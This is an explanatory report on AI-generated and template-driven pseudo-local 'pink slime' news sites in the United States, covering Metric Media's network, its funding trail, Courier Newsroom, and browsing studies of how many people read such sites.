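# AI-generated pseudo-local news and its use in debates over technology regulation

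## What pseudo-local news is and how it is made

A pseudo-local news site looks like a community newspaper or a small independent newsroom, but a distant operator produces its articles in bulk and obscures who is behind it. Americans often call such sites "pink slime", after a processed-beef filler, though they mostly use the term for the partisan networks. More than a thousand of these sites were online in the United States by 2024. Their operators have mainly focused on elections, but the sites have also appeared in a county dispute over a solar farm and, in 2026, in the debate over regulating artificial intelligence (AI).

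Pseudo-local news is presented as local or independent, produced centrally and largely by automation, and run by an operator who hides an interest from readers. The claim to be local or independent usually begins with the name. The Boston Times and The Miami Chronicle, for example, sound like old city papers. Both appear in *Sad Milestone* (2024) by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news outlets. NewsGuard believes that a former Florida deputy sheriff living in Moscow runs them. Central production leaves technical traces. In *NELA-PS*, Horne and Gruppi (2024) looked up the internet addresses of 1,072 supposedly separate local outlets in January 2024 and found that they shared only 16.

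Operators hide their interests to varying degrees. The California Courier describes its mission as "transparency". The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election* (2026) discusses it alongside a group of "local" sites linked to the Lincoln Club, a conservative political organization. Researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which tracks disinformation, had found that several of those sites, including The Angeleno and the Keystone Courier, named their owner, Lincoln Media, only deep in their privacy policies. Few readers are likely to see a disclosure placed there.

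Openly partisan outlets fall outside the definition. Horne and Gruppi give Breitbart and Newsmax as examples. These outlets' funding may be just as hard to trace, but neither poses as a neutral local paper. Chain ownership alone does not make an outlet pseudo-local either. Research that Horne and Gruppi cite found more partisan sources in Sinclair Broadcast Group's local television news, but its stations are real and anyone can look up their owner. Labelled sponsored content is also excluded. It may be as slanted as a pink slime site, but readers can see from the label whose argument it is.

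Real newsrooms that use AI are a separate category. In *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues keep a list of AI content farms, which are sites that publish large volumes of machine-written articles with little human review. They exclude any outlet whose editors effectively oversee the software.

Partisan outlets that employ reporters are hard to classify. NewsGuard includes Courier Newsroom and States Newsroom on its pink slime list, along with Metric Media, the largest US network, because it looks for partisan backing behind a neutral front, whether or not the outlet uses automation. Horne and Gruppi treat automation as typical and include neither Courier Newsroom nor States Newsroom. The narrower definition is better for understanding how the sites work, but the best-known count uses the broader one.

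### From cheap writers to language models

Companies were mass-producing local news before AI software did the work. Journatic, which the former television reporter Brian Timpone started in 2006, sold local news to papers that had cut their own staff. It handled police blotters, building permits and school sports, which need patience more than skill. Poynter (2012) described the arrangement through the account of Ryan Smith, a Chicago freelancer who edited copy for $10 an hour. Workers in the Philippines gathered the information and, according to one of them, also wrote the stories. TV Technology's *Newspapers outsource local journalism to the Philippines; Is TV next?* reports that the pay could be as low as 35 cents a story. Writers pressed a button to pick a random alias.

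Staff who called sources gave the client newspaper's name and used a number with a local area code. Smith once called a Houston school principal for a "Student of the Week" item and had no good reply when the principal suggested he come by the next day. Smith compared the product to pink slime, which people had eaten without thinking about it until someone told them what it was.

Timpone told Poynter that Journatic had never used aliases and that only a sister site, BlockShopper, had, partly because Google News required a byline. Michigan Public's *Fake bylines reveal hidden costs of local news* (2012) reports that within a week, newspapers in Chicago, Houston and San Francisco had acknowledged dozens of items from Journatic under fake names. The newspapers had signed up to save money. After the Chicago Tribune's suburban service began using Journatic, it laid off 20 of its 40 staff and then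 carried three times as much content.

Journatic's customers were real newspapers with known owners. Readers did not know who wrote the stories, but the stories had no hidden sponsor, so this was pseudo-local writing in genuine local papers. Pseudo-local sites emerged when operators kept the cheap production but published without a newspaper.

Templates made production cheaper still. A program takes a public table with one row for each place, such as petrol prices or census figures, and inserts the data from each row into the same fixed sentences. Much of the automated material on these sites came from federal data releases, according to earlier research that Horne and Gruppi cite. Twice a day from March 2021 to January 2024, Horne and Gruppi saved every new article from 1,093 outlets, 967 of them Metric Media's, and collected 7.9 million articles in total.

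The average article in that collection ran to 134 words, against 517 in a comparison set from 313 genuine local outlets. Both sets averaged about seven articles per outlet per day, so the pattern of output is a better clue to automation than the volume. The number of articles per outlet was skewed among the genuine newsrooms, as human work tends to be, and nearly uniform among the pink slime sites, which Horne and Gruppi read as a mark of automation. The pink slime sites' combined output also swung between about 1,000 and 30,000 articles a day, which no group of human staffs would produce. The sites constantly copied from one another and sometimes from real journalism. In the periods that Horne and Gruppi compared, between May 2021 and August 2022, the sites reproduced 36,063 articles from genuine local newsrooms and 12,447 from the Associated Press.

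A template can only produce stories from facts arranged in rows, as in a spreadsheet. Since 2023, operators have also been able to use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These can turn a press release, a competitor's article or a one-line instruction into a finished story in whatever tone the operator wants.

Language models can also produce a story from nothing, which a template cannot easily do. In October 2025, an AI content farm called News 24 reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to cancel its sponsorship of the Super Bowl, though Coca-Cola was not a sponsor. NewsGuard (2026) recorded that advertisements for Expedia and AT&T ran with the story.

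An invented example shows the difference between the methods. Suppose that the town of Alder Falls, which does not exist, issued 14 building permits in March, against nine in March of the year before. A freelancer overseas reads the permit list and files this under a made-up name:

> Alder Falls issued 14 building permits last month, five more than a year ago. The largest is for a barn on Mill Road.

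A template has its sentence ready before the data arrive, and the program fills it in for every town in the state:

> Alder Falls issued 14 building permits in March, up 55.6 percent from March of last year, according to state data.

A language model gets the same figures, along with an instruction to stress the burden of regulation:

> Alder Falls is building again, with permits up by more than half. But local builders fear that new state rules could stall the recovery.

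A person read the list and mentioned the barn. The operator chose to include the worried builders, and a reader who checked the permit figures would find the figures correct.

### Why the sites look local

Local newspapers have been disappearing for two decades, and pseudo-local sites have less competition where they are gone. Fortune (2025), citing the annual survey by Northwestern University's Medill journalism school, reported that the United States had 7,325 newspapers in 2005 and 4,490 in 2025, with 136 closures in the final year. A news desert is a county or community with no local newspaper, though some studies also count places with only one. PRSA's *As Newspapers Close, News Deserts Expand, Report Finds* (2025) gives Medill's count as 213 such counties, up from 150 in 2005, and another 1,524 counties with only one source of local news. About 50 million Americans live with little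 or no reliable coverage of their own area. Only browsing data can show whether people in those places read pseudo-local sites more than others do.

Medill Local News Initiative's *The State of Local News 2025* (2025) also found that, despite the decline, genuine digital-only local sites are multiplying and many are thriving. This is good for readers, but unfortunately it also means that an unfamiliar local title with no print edition and no office in town is no longer suspicious in itself.

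The other attraction is trust. Americans tend to trust local news, Horne and Gruppi write, and a site that passes for a local paper may benefit from that trust. Tim Franklin, who holds Medill's chair in local news, told Poynter that the small independent owners now giving up were "the ones that were trusted", because they tended to live in the communities their papers covered. The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than its frequent repetition suggests. The studies behind Horne and Gruppi's statement date from 2019 and 2021, before AI-written sites spread. Readers who trust a paper because its owner lives nearby also may not trust an unfamiliar website that uses their town's name.

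### How many there are, and what they are for

NewsGuard counted 1,265 pink slime sites in the United States in June 2024, compared with 1,213 daily newspapers. It concluded that a website claiming to cover local news was more likely than not to be fake. The comparison doesn't support that conclusion because it leaves out weekly papers, which make up most of the country's newspapers, as well as broadcasters and digital-only newsrooms.

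The domestic networks had not grown since 2022. NewsGuard's *Secretly Partisan-Funded Websites Posing as Independent Local News Sites* (2022) reported 1,202 such sites, compared with 1,230 daily newspapers. The 2024 total of 1,265 included 64 newly identified sites from the Moscow operation, leaving 1,201 others, one fewer than in 2022.

AI content farms have multiplied much faster. NewsGuard's analysts found the first 49, in seven languages, in April 2023 by searching for stock phrases that chatbots produce, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The rise of AI-generated news websites*. By March 2026, Sadeghi and colleagues had found 3,006 in 16 languages, and NewsGuard reported 300 to 500 new ones a month. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* put the number at over 3,700 in the summer of 2026.

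Some of the increase probably comes from better detection. NewsGuard now runs sites through software from the company Pangram Labs before its analysts check the results, so it no longer depends on operators leaving a chatbot's stock phrases in the text. The list is still only a minimum count. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) describes a separate count that passed 15,000 sites in French alone.

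The pink slime list and the AI content farm list cover different kinds of sites, so adding them together would be a mistake. Most pink slime sites predate language models, and many AI content farms have names like Times Business News and don't claim to be local. Some sites qualify for both lists. NewsGuard, for example, ties 358 of the content farms on its list to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation whose websites imitate local papers in the United States and Europe.

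Neither list measures readership, since a site with no visitors counts as much as a popular one. Advertising data are a slightly better guide. In *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization*, Flynn and Fischer (2026) published figures from the measurement firm DoubleVerify showing that monthly ad requests from low-quality AI sites rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September. However, those figures cover AI sites of every kind, and an ad request doesn't prove that a person read the page.

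Operators have three main motives, and one site can serve several. Some want political influence. Axios' *Dark money news outlets outpacing local daily newspapers* (2024) reports that 45 per cent of the pink slime sites in NewsGuard's 2024 count targeted swing states. Others want advertising income, and Sadeghi and colleagues point out that automated ad exchanges pay sites regardless of page quality. A third group wants a high search ranking, for themselves or for a client. Lawfare describes state-backed propaganda outlets that seek high rankings to get their claims into the answers of AI chatbots.

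Chatbot answers in the United States already draw on partisan sites. NewsGuard's analysts tested seven chatbots before the 2026 midterm elections and published the results in Politico magazine, which Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) excerpts. Of 168 responses, 48.2 per cent cited a pink slime site, and in 7.7 per cent the text cited nothing else. The analysts had based their questions on recent stories from 12 such sites, so the share for ordinary election questions is probably a good deal lower. But only one response mentioned that the source was partisan, and voters could encounter a site's claims in the responses without visiting it.

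## Metric Media: how the largest US network works and who pays for it

Most pink slime sites in the United States belong to one network, named after the company Metric Media. *Pink Slime*, a collection of investigations by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, puts the network at more than 1,100 sites. Much of what is publicly known about the network's funding comes from those investigations.

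### From 450 sites to more than 1,200

In October 2019 the Lansing State Journal reported that about three dozen unfamiliar "local" news sites had appeared in Michigan. Other reporters soon brought the total to around 200. Priyanjana Bengani, a researcher at the Tow Center, then searched nationwide. *Hundreds of ‘pink slime’ local news outlets are distributing algorithmic stories* (2019), published in Columbia Journalism Review that December, reported that she had found at least 450 linked sites, 189 of which Metric Media had set up within the previous year.

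Bengani linked the sites through shared technical details. An analytics identifier, for example, is a short code that a site's owner places on each page so that a service such as Google Analytics can count visitors. Sites with the same code normally report to the same account. One such code appeared on Metric Media's sites, on Illinois sites from a sister company and on a group of legal newspapers that dates from 2004. About 25 server addresses hosted the entire network. Such overlap can mean a shared supplier rather than a shared owner, so she also compared bylines, privacy policies and company records.

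By August 2020 Bengani had counted more than 1,200 sites, over 960 of them Metric Media's. The company had sites in every state except Illinois, where its sister company already ran 34. Many sites had names that joined a compass point to a place, such as SW Oklahoma News and NE Ohio Times. The operators had registered more than 700 new domains in the second half of 2019 and had the sites running by the end of January 2020, so the pandemic did not cause this growth. Much of the expansion was already under way when Bengani published her first count.

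The network's present size is less certain. In winter 2023 Metric Media claimed more than 1,300 community news sites. The Tow Center's figure was lower, and Horne and Gruppi collected articles from 967 Metric Media outlets. Parts of the network were inactive by then, including many of the 128 Local News Network sites. The detailed measurements all stop in January 2024. NewsGuard's chatbot test before the 2026 midterms used recent stories from 12 pink slime sites, so some sites of this type were still active. But that is weak evidence of how much Metric Media itself was publishing.

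### Who runs it

The company records repeatedly name Brian Timpone, the founder of Journatic, and Bradley Cameron, who runs the management consultancy Situation Management Group. Los Angeles Magazine names Timpone as the founder of Metric Media, while the Tow Center names Cameron and dates the company to 2019. Bengani could not establish a link between the two men that year, but public records later listed both as executives of another company in the network, Pipeline Media.

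Timpone's company Journatic became Locality Labs, or LocalLabs, after the fake-byline scandal of 2012, and later became Pipeline Media. The other main companies are Franklin Archer, whose chief executive was Timpone's brother Michael; Newsinator, which Iowa's company register lists as another name for the same business; and Local Government Information Services (LGIS), which publishes the Illinois sites. Timpone set up LGIS with Dan Proft, a conservative radio host who also ran political committees.

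A reader looking for the owner of an Illinois site in 2020 could have found three different companies. The About page named LGIS, the terms of service named Locality Labs, and Newsinator held the copyright for the site's phone app.

The network denies any political leaning. On the About page that its sites share, the company promises "objective, data-driven information without political bias" and "100% original reporting", according to Media Bias/Fact Check's *Metric Media*. The related charity, the Metric Media Foundation, claims that its freelancers work with "no political bias or favoritism", according to NewsGuard's *Metric Media Network*. In an announcement quoted by The Sacramento Bee, Kyle Barnett, then Metric Media's general manager, said the mission was to "revitalize community news".

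In an earlier remark quoted by Columbia Journalism Review, Timpone was more candid about himself: "I'm a biased guy. I'm a Republican." A Republican can publish a neutral newspaper, so the claim of neutrality has to be judged by what the sites publish.

### What the sites publish

In *Local Journalism without Journalists*, Royal and Napoli made the fullest count of how much of Metric Media's content is automated. They recorded the content of 999 of its outlets over 78 days. Software had produced 97 per cent of it, and nearly two-thirds of the outlets carried no articles by human writers. An earlier conference version, *Local Journalism Without Journalists* (2022), counts more than 200,000 unique stories. The sites prioritised partisan state and national stories over local news. These data predate ChatGPT, so "automated" here means produced from templates rather than by language models.

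The finding fits the earlier evidence. Over two weeks in late 2019, Bengani collected more than 15,000 unique stories, of which only about 100 had human bylines. The 15,000 stories appeared more than 50,000 times across the network's sites.

The network often uses software for harmless filler, such as petrol prices, and people for political stories, but its templates can carry political messages too. In 2021 it published around 9,000 stories about teachers who had signed an online pledge to keep teaching critical race theory, an approach to racism that conservatives were campaigning to remove from schools. It ran stories even when there were no new signatures to report, and one headline read that "no new teachers in West New York" had signed that week. It also ran at least 1,400 stories about candidates who supported term limits for Congress, each about a single candidate.

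The most recent study of the network's content, Cordeiro's *Micro-Targeted Pseudo-Local News* (2026), analysed about 7,500 article summaries published between July 2019 and January 2024. A program that scores the emotional tone of words classed 62 per cent of them as neutral, 27 per cent as positive and 11 per cent as negative. Cordeiro interprets the neutral majority as camouflage for a small share of partisan articles. But neutral wording is a poor test of political intent, because a plain report that four local teachers had signed a pledge might well score as neutral and still help hostile readers find them.

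Cordeiro also sorted the summaries by shared words and settled on five groups: population change, religion and culture, local government and crime, business, and education. Cordeiro treats all five as parts of a conservative agenda. The Tow Center's reporting supports this interpretation for the religion group, but Cordeiro used that reporting to interpret the group, so it is not independent confirmation. The interpretation is much less convincing for the population group, whose leading words include "county", "census" and "age". One would expect those words from any publisher that feeds census tables into templates. The sample is also small, at roughly seven summaries per site over four and a half years.

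Comparing what the sites covered with what they ignored gives stronger evidence of bias. In 2021 Columbia Journalism Review reported that Metric Media's eight Montana sites had not covered wildfires or wolf-hunting rules, but had run several stories about one US Senate primary in which a super PAC was promoting a Green Party candidate. The super PAC's only donor was the political arm of a conservative group, Citizens for Self-Governance. None of the stories mentioned the donor, or that the group was working with Metric Media.

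### From a client's message to a local story

That collaboration ran through Community Newsmaker, an online tool that Metric Media launched in 2020. Anyone could use it to pitch a story, but some advocacy groups also had pages of their own. As the groups and Metric Media presented it, the process went like this:

1. A client gets a page. Citizens for Self-Governance was a client of Cameron's consultancy, and its Convention of States project, which seeks constitutional amendments to limit federal power, had a page on the Newsmaker site.
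2. The client sends its supporters there. Mark Meckler, the group's founding president, recorded a video for them, and a quotation from him on the page read: "This is how we set the narrative."
3. A supporter fills in a form, suggesting a headline and attaching a picture. The advocacy group CatholicVote offered a choice of seven topics, including abortion and school choice, and a 30-minute interview with a writer.
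4. A Metric Media writer turns the pitch or interview into an article, which appears on a site with a local name.

The Tow Center could not establish that any particular article began as a Newsmaker pitch, but it did find articles that appear to have come from such pitches. In October and November 2020, more than a dozen stories presented members of Convention of States as individual voters, mostly without mentioning their role in the group. In one headline, SE Vegas News called the group's district captain a "Henderson resident" with a message about politicians.

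The network also created some of the news it reported. Before the 2020 election, Franklin Archer paid for Facebook advertisements that asked people to answer surveys, usually of one question, on a Google form. Metric Media's Catholic Tribune sites then reported the answers under headlines such as "Swing State Poll: Wisconsin Catholics overwhelmingly reject 'Black Lives Matter' principles". People who click on an advertisement are not a representative sample of a state's Catholics, but CatholicVote spent about $9,000 to $10,700 promoting the results.

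Business clients of Cameron's consultancy received similar treatment. One was Ashford Inc., which advises hotel owners. During the pandemic, more than 100 near-identical stories on Metric Media sites quoted employees of Ashford and related companies, some of whom complained about the "vulture tactics" of lenders. Several versions attributed the same words to different people. Ashford's chief executive, Monty Bennett, told the Tow Center that most of its findings were wrong but did not say which.

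None of these cases includes proof of payment for a particular article. The New York Times came closer in 2020. According to Los Angeles Magazine, the newspaper confirmed that Ian Prior, a political professional who had worked for a Republican committee, had requested one story and had paid for articles about the Republican senators Lindsey Graham and Roy Blunt. InfluenceWatch's *Metric Media* quotes the newspaper's description of the sites as "a pay to play network".

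### Following the money

Private companies in the United States do not have to publish their accounts, so the Tow Center worked from the payers' side. Non-profits list their grants and large contractors on annual tax returns, and political committees report their spending. Bengani searched both for the names of the network's companies. These are some of the larger payments that she found:

| Payer | Recipient | Year | Amount | Stated purpose |
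|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty Principles, Proft's super PAC | Newsinator | 2016 | $311,409 | Newspaper advertising |
| Illinois Opportunity Project, an advocacy group | Locality Labs and Newsinator | 2017–18 | $440,937 | Consulting |
| American Independent Media, a conservative non-profit | Franklin Archer | 2019 | $196,000 | Site implementation and news creation |
| DonorsTrust | Metric Media Foundation | 2019 | $172,500 | General operations |
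| DonorsTrust | Metric Media Foundation | 2020 | $1.27 million | General operations |
| Restoration PAC | Pipeline Advisors and Pipeline Media | 2021–22 | $1,366,572 | Consulting and production costs |
| People Who Play by the Rules PAC | Pipeline Media | 2022 | $226,668 | Text messages, robocalls and websites |
| Defend Texas Liberty PAC | Pipeline Advisors | 2022 | $57,075 | Advertising |

DonorsTrust passes donors' money to mostly conservative causes. The donors get a tax deduction, and DonorsTrust does not have to name them. In 2019 it gave the Metric Media Foundation the largest grant the foundation received. That year the foundation paid Franklin Archer, a company run by Timpone's brother, $236,750 for "publishing", which was more than half of the foundation's income. An anonymous donor could therefore help fund the company with a tax-deductible gift.

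The last three rows of the table add up to the $1.6 million that the Tow Center reported in October 2022, shortly before the midterm elections. Most of the money behind the committees came from two men. Richard Uihlein, who founded a shipping-supply company, gave at least $13.7 million to Restoration PAC and more than $28 million to People Who Play by the Rules, which Proft ran. Tim Dunn, a Texas oil executive, gave more than $5 million to Defend Texas Liberty. Dunn was also an executive of Pipeline Media, so he was funding a customer of a business he helped manage.

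Over 80 per cent of the $1.6 million went on Restoration's vaguely described consulting and production, and nearly all of the Illinois committee's payments were for text messages and automated calls, so it would be wrong to describe the total as payment for favourable news. Cameron's lawyers also dispute the largest part. They told the Tow Center that Pipeline Advisors had never received money from political committees and had no relation to Pipeline Media. The committees' own filings contradict the first claim, and Timpone and Cameron were executives of both companies.

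News coverage accompanied the payments. In January and February 2022, Metric Media's Texas sites published more than 50 stories featuring Donald Huffines, a candidate for governor whom Defend Texas Liberty supported. The committee paid Pipeline Advisors in March. Huffines came third with 12 per cent of the vote. The network also ran nearly 100 stories promoting the policies of the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a free-market think tank on whose board Dunn sat, and several attacking renewable energy.

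A later Columbia Journalism Review article put spending on the network in 2021 and 2022 at $14 million. Nearly $5 million of that came from the Metric Media Foundation itself, so not all of it was new money from outside. Restoration of America, a non-profit that Uihlein backs, paid about a third of the total to a company called Salvo Page for "research & consulting". Timpone had signed Salvo Page's formation papers.

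Readers of the sites would have seen almost none of this. The About pages, where they existed, mentioned a licensing agreement with the Metric Media Foundation, which sounds like a charity for local news. A reader who looked up the foundation's tax return, then searched other organizations' returns for grants to it, still could not have traced the money past DonorsTrust. The network's printed newspapers were inconsistent about disclosure. In 2022 its Arizona paper, the Grand Canyon Times, labelled pages that a political committee had paid for, while the Illinois papers carried only a note from LGIS about helping readers assess their elected officials.

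### What the records leave out

Funding records become public slowly, particularly those of non-profits. DonorsTrust's return for 2020 is dated November 15, 2021, so the $1.27 million grant became visible a year after the presidential election. The Tow Center published its account of the 2019 grants in October 2021, roughly two to three years after they were made. Political committees report much faster. Defend Texas Liberty disclosed its March 2022 payment in May, so the Tow Center could publish its findings before that year's vote.

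Even complete filings would not show what a grant for "general operations" bought, or whether a donor influenced any story. Payments can also pass through intermediaries. The Tow Center found no payments for the printed papers that CatholicVote and an Arizona committee had helped to distribute, perhaps because federal rules require reports on only a narrow range of advertising. The largest gap is that a company that hires the network directly appears in neither set of records. Ashford's link to the network became known through the articles and Cameron's client list. For anyone studying an industry's influence on regulation, finding no payment in these records is therefore very weak evidence that none was made.

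### Courier Newsroom under the same tests

Democratic donors have built networks too, and the best known is Courier Newsroom. Tara McGowan, a Democratic strategist, launched it through the political non-profit Acronym, which planned to raise $75 million to influence the 2020 election cycle. Her company Good Information Inc. now owns Courier, which had ten newsrooms by late 2023, mostly in swing states.

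Courier's local reporting is far better than Metric Media's. When the Tow Center visited its Michigan outlet, The 'Gander, before the 2022 midterms, it found two reporters and two editors who lived in the state and had worked for local publications. Some national stories run on several Courier sites with only small changes. In August 2022, the Virginia and Arizona outlets ran almost identical articles about how Democrats had helped each state. But people write most of Courier's output, whereas the Tow Center estimates that software generates more than 90 per cent of Metric Media's.

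Courier's record on disclosure is mixed. In 2020 NewsGuard gave it a failing grade for pursuing a partisan agenda without disclosing it. Courier then hired Jay Rosen, a journalism professor, and added a statement of political values to each site's About page. It named its larger funders only on request until November 2023, when it listed four investors online. Three of those are organizations, including one called Technology for Democracy, so readers may still not know whose money it is. But they can learn Courier's politics from its sites, which they can't do with Metric Media.

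Courier is also unusually open about wanting to change votes. Before the 2022 midterms, it used 5,200 voters to test a Facebook advertisement for a 'Gander article and reported that opposition to making abortion a crime again rose by four percentage points. The figure is Courier's own, and it uses such tests to impress potential partners. By mid-November it had spent about $800,000 on abortion-related Facebook advertisements. Matthew Pressman, who teaches journalism at Seton Hall University, told the Tow Center that he saw nothing radical in a news organization having a political viewpoint if it was open about it. But he compared the voter testing to political campaign work and suggested that Courier move it to a separate organization.

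## The browsing studies: how many people read these sites

The best evidence of how many people read these sites comes from browsing data, which record the web addresses people open. The networks' funding and article counts don't measure readership. Two large studies used browsing data, one from the months around the 2020 presidential election and the other from August and September 2021. Both found very small audiences, but their data predate ChatGPT.

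### The 2020 election

Moore, Dahlke and colleagues (2023), in *The Consumption of Pink Slime Journalism*, matched 21 million website visits by 1,238 US adults to a list of 1,627 pink slime outlets, including Courier Newsroom's. They found that 3.7 per cent of Americans had visited at least one.

That percentage rests on few people, since 3.7 per cent of 1,238 is about 46. For a simple random sample, the standard error is the square root of 0.037 × 0.963 ÷ 1,238, or about 0.54 percentage points, which gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 2.6 to 4.8 per cent. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because researchers usually give some panel respondents more weight than others to match the population. Moore, Dahlke and Hancock (2023) weighted a similar sample in *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2020 US election*, and their published range is about 1.4 times as wide as the simple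 formula would give. The same widening here would give about 2.2 to 5.2 per cent.

The United States has about 260 million adults, so 3.7 per cent would be nearly 10 million people. But a single click in several months counted as exposure. The heaviest reader saw ten articles, probably in one session, Ross Dahlke said in Local News Initiative's *As ‘pink slime’ aims to fill local news vacuum, is anyone reading?*. The 46 visitors therefore accounted for fewer than 460 of the 21 million visits, or less than about one in 46,000. In the same period, 36.4 per cent of people visited a genuine local news site and 39.1 per cent visited a known misinformation site.

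The study makes it unlikely that any large part of the public read pink slime habitually, but it is less informative about rare heavy readers. When a sample of 1,238 contains none, a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the sample size) puts the upper limit at about 0.24 per cent of the population. That would still allow for some 600,000 adults who read these sites regularly.

The visitors also ignored most of what the sites published. "Nobody read any of those stories in our data," Ryan Moore told Local News Initiative about the automated filler, which made up well over half of the output. Lepird and Carley (2023), summarising the study in *Comparison of Online Maneuvers by Authentic and Inauthentic Local News Organizations*, report that stories about petrol prices alone accounted for 22 per cent of the articles. The most-read stories were political, although the sites published few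 of them. Findings based on everything a network publishes, such as Cordeiro's finding that most summaries were neutral in tone, therefore probably understate how partisan the sites were to their visitors.

Browsing data can't show whether those people believed what they read or noticed anything odd about the site. The nearest evidence, which concerns a different kind of site, comes from Dahlke and Hancock (2025). In *Untrustworthy Website Exposure and Election Beliefs*, they found that people who visited untrustworthy websites around the 2020 election were 17.3 per cent more likely to reject a certified result. This is an association, and people who already doubted the result may have sought those sites out. In the sister study by Moore, Dahlke and Hancock, visitors to untrustworthy sites averaged 22.8 visits in five weeks, more than twice as many as the heaviest pink slime reader made.

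### News deserts

Moore and colleagues found no relationship between living in a news desert and visiting a pink slime site, but their data included about 46 visitors, so they could have detected only a large difference. The finding is therefore weak evidence against the common fear that pseudo-local sites win readers where real newspapers have closed.

Greene, Pisharody and colleagues (2024) used far more data in *An evaluation of online information acquisition in US news deserts*. Their records came from millions of desktop users of Microsoft's Edge browser who had agreed to share diagnostic information, and covered roughly a tenth of all desktop browsing in the United States. For each county and each day in August and September 2021, they counted visits to nearly 1,300 pink slime domains per million page requests. Using a rate kept a county from scoring higher merely because more people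 lived there.

Pink slime sites received almost no traffic. The researchers compared counties that had no local newspaper, known as news deserts, with the rest in three ways: directly, by matching counties with similar populations, incomes and politics, and by removing differences between states and between days. Each time, the news deserts had slightly fewer visits to pink slime sites, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The results were similar when the researchers widened the definition of a news desert to counties with at most one paper, or to counties with no daily.

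A study can also find "no significant difference" because it has too little data, so the precision of this result matters. In the plain comparison, news deserts had 0.09 fewer visits per million requests, with a standard error of 0.22, which gives a 95 per cent range from about 0.5 fewer visits to 0.3 more. The other two comparisons put the largest plausible increase even lower. Any extra reading in news deserts was therefore tiny in absolute terms, though it could still have been a large proportional increase because the starting level was close to zero.

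Results for other sites were similar. Greene and colleagues also tracked more than 1,300 low-quality news sites, which academics or fact-checkers had rated as poor sources on at least two lists. The median county without a newspaper had 721 views of these sites per million requests, compared with 1,461 in counties with two or more papers, though the gap disappeared in the statistical models. There was some evidence that people in news deserts read more national news instead. All three models showed this pattern, but the difference was significant only in the third, where it was about as large as the one between Philadelphia and New York.

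Neither study supports the idea that pink slime thrives where newspapers have died. It may never have depended on local readers at all. Dahlke told Local News Initiative that the average pink slime article was about 500 miles from the person reading it, which suggests that many visitors followed a link rather than looking for news of their own town. (Genuine local news did no better, at about 600 miles.)

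Still, the finding is now five years old. It covers August and September 2021, outside any national election season, and these networks tend to be quieter between elections. The list of sites came from investigations published in 2019 and 2020. Local newspapers have also weakened since. Editor and Publisher's *Local news losses accelerate as digital traffic plunges, Medill warns* (2026) reports that closures are speeding up and that the surviving papers' online audiences are shrinking. Researchers would need to repeat the study before applying its result to news deserts in 2026.

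### Facebook: fewer posts, more advertising

Facebook supplied 17.7 per cent of visits to pink slime sites in 2020, according to *Trends of Pink Slime Journalism Advertisement Expenditure and Spread on Facebook* (Lepird, Ng and Carley, 2025), which takes the figure from Moore's study. Lepird and Carley had earlier cited 23.4 per cent from the same study, perhaps from a different draft. Both figures are more than three times the 5.6 per cent that Moore, Dahlke and Hancock found for untrustworthy websites in general that year.

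Lepird and colleagues collected public Facebook posts that linked to pink slime sites and searched Facebook's advertising library for the networks' names. Each impression in the last column is one display of an advertisement, so one person can account for many. That column also includes a third network, the left-leaning American Independent.

| Election year | Posts on Facebook pages linking to Metric Media | Metric Media's Facebook advertising | Courier's Facebook advertising | Ad impressions, three networks |
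|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 392,849 | $208,604 | $910,158 | 105.8 million |
| 2022 | 213,249 | $400,039 | None found | 43.8 million |
| 2024 | 4,735 (to August) | $977,253 | $6,909,696 | 328.2 million |

The count of posts for 2024 stops in August, when Meta closed the tool that supplied it. It therefore omits the autumn, which Cordeiro found was the busiest season for Metric Media's pages in both 2020 and 2022. But even if the last four months had brought ten times as many posts as the first eight, the year's total would have been only about 52,000. Lepird and colleagues conclude that the company decided to pay for attention instead of posting for free. That explanation fits the company's advertising budget, which more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2024.

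Most of the growth in advertising, however, came from Courier. It accounted for about 87 per cent of the $7.95 million that the three networks spent in 2024, so the total is a poor guide to the activity of automated sites. The entry for 2022 is also doubtful, because the Tow Center found that Courier bought abortion-related Facebook advertisements that year. Lepird and colleagues searched by advertiser name and may have missed advertisements that Courier bought under another name.

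In the 2020 browsing data, Moore and colleagues found that people under 30 and supporters of Joe Biden were more likely than others to visit pink slime sites, although most of the sites lean right. Some of the young Biden supporters may have clicked on a Courier advertisement. Courier spent over four times as much on Facebook as Metric Media in 2020. Over the whole period that Lepird and colleagues studied, people under 35 made up 41 per cent of the audience for Courier's advertisements and 17 per cent of the audience for Metric Media's. The sample included so few visitors that the pattern could also be chance.

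It is harder to say whether the advertising led people to share the sites. Lepird and colleagues argue that it did, because the sites with larger budgets also appeared in more Facebook group posts. The relationship is modest, with spending accounting for about 35 per cent of the variation between sites. Cause and effect could also be reversed, if the networks chose to promote sites that were already popular.

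Most unpaid posts drew little response. Cordeiro collected 7,510 posts from Metric Media's Facebook pages between April 2017 and February 2024 and found that a typical one got a handful of likes and perhaps a share or two. Many pages had only a few dozen to a few hundred followers. The collection is a small fraction of what the pages published, and it contains no information about paid promotion. Lepird and Carley also found low engagement among posts about elections, where links to pink slime sites averaged 7.3 likes, compared with 27.2 for links to genuine local news. The standard deviation for the pink slime links was 59.4, so their average came largely from a few popular posts.

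*Comparing How Different News Types Are Shared on Different Platforms* (Lepird, 2024) seems to contradict this. It reports that during the 2022 midterms, pink slime got more engagement on Facebook, relative to a page's number of followers, than any other type of news. Lepird calls this worrying, but small pages do well on this measure almost automatically. Five likes on a page with 50 followers is a rate of 10 per cent, which a national newspaper with millions of followers could not approach. About a fifth of the pink slime posts were on the smallest quarter of pages, while most national news was on the largest.

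### Reading outside the browser

Both browsing studies count only people who opened a page, so they miss those who read a pseudo-local story in other ways, most obviously in a Facebook feed. The browser's address stays the same while a person scrolls, so the record shows a visit to Facebook but none of the headlines. In autumn 2020, one Metric Media advertisement titled "President Trump addresses Catholics directly" received 275,000 impressions. The 3.7 per cent does not include people who read that headline and kept scrolling.

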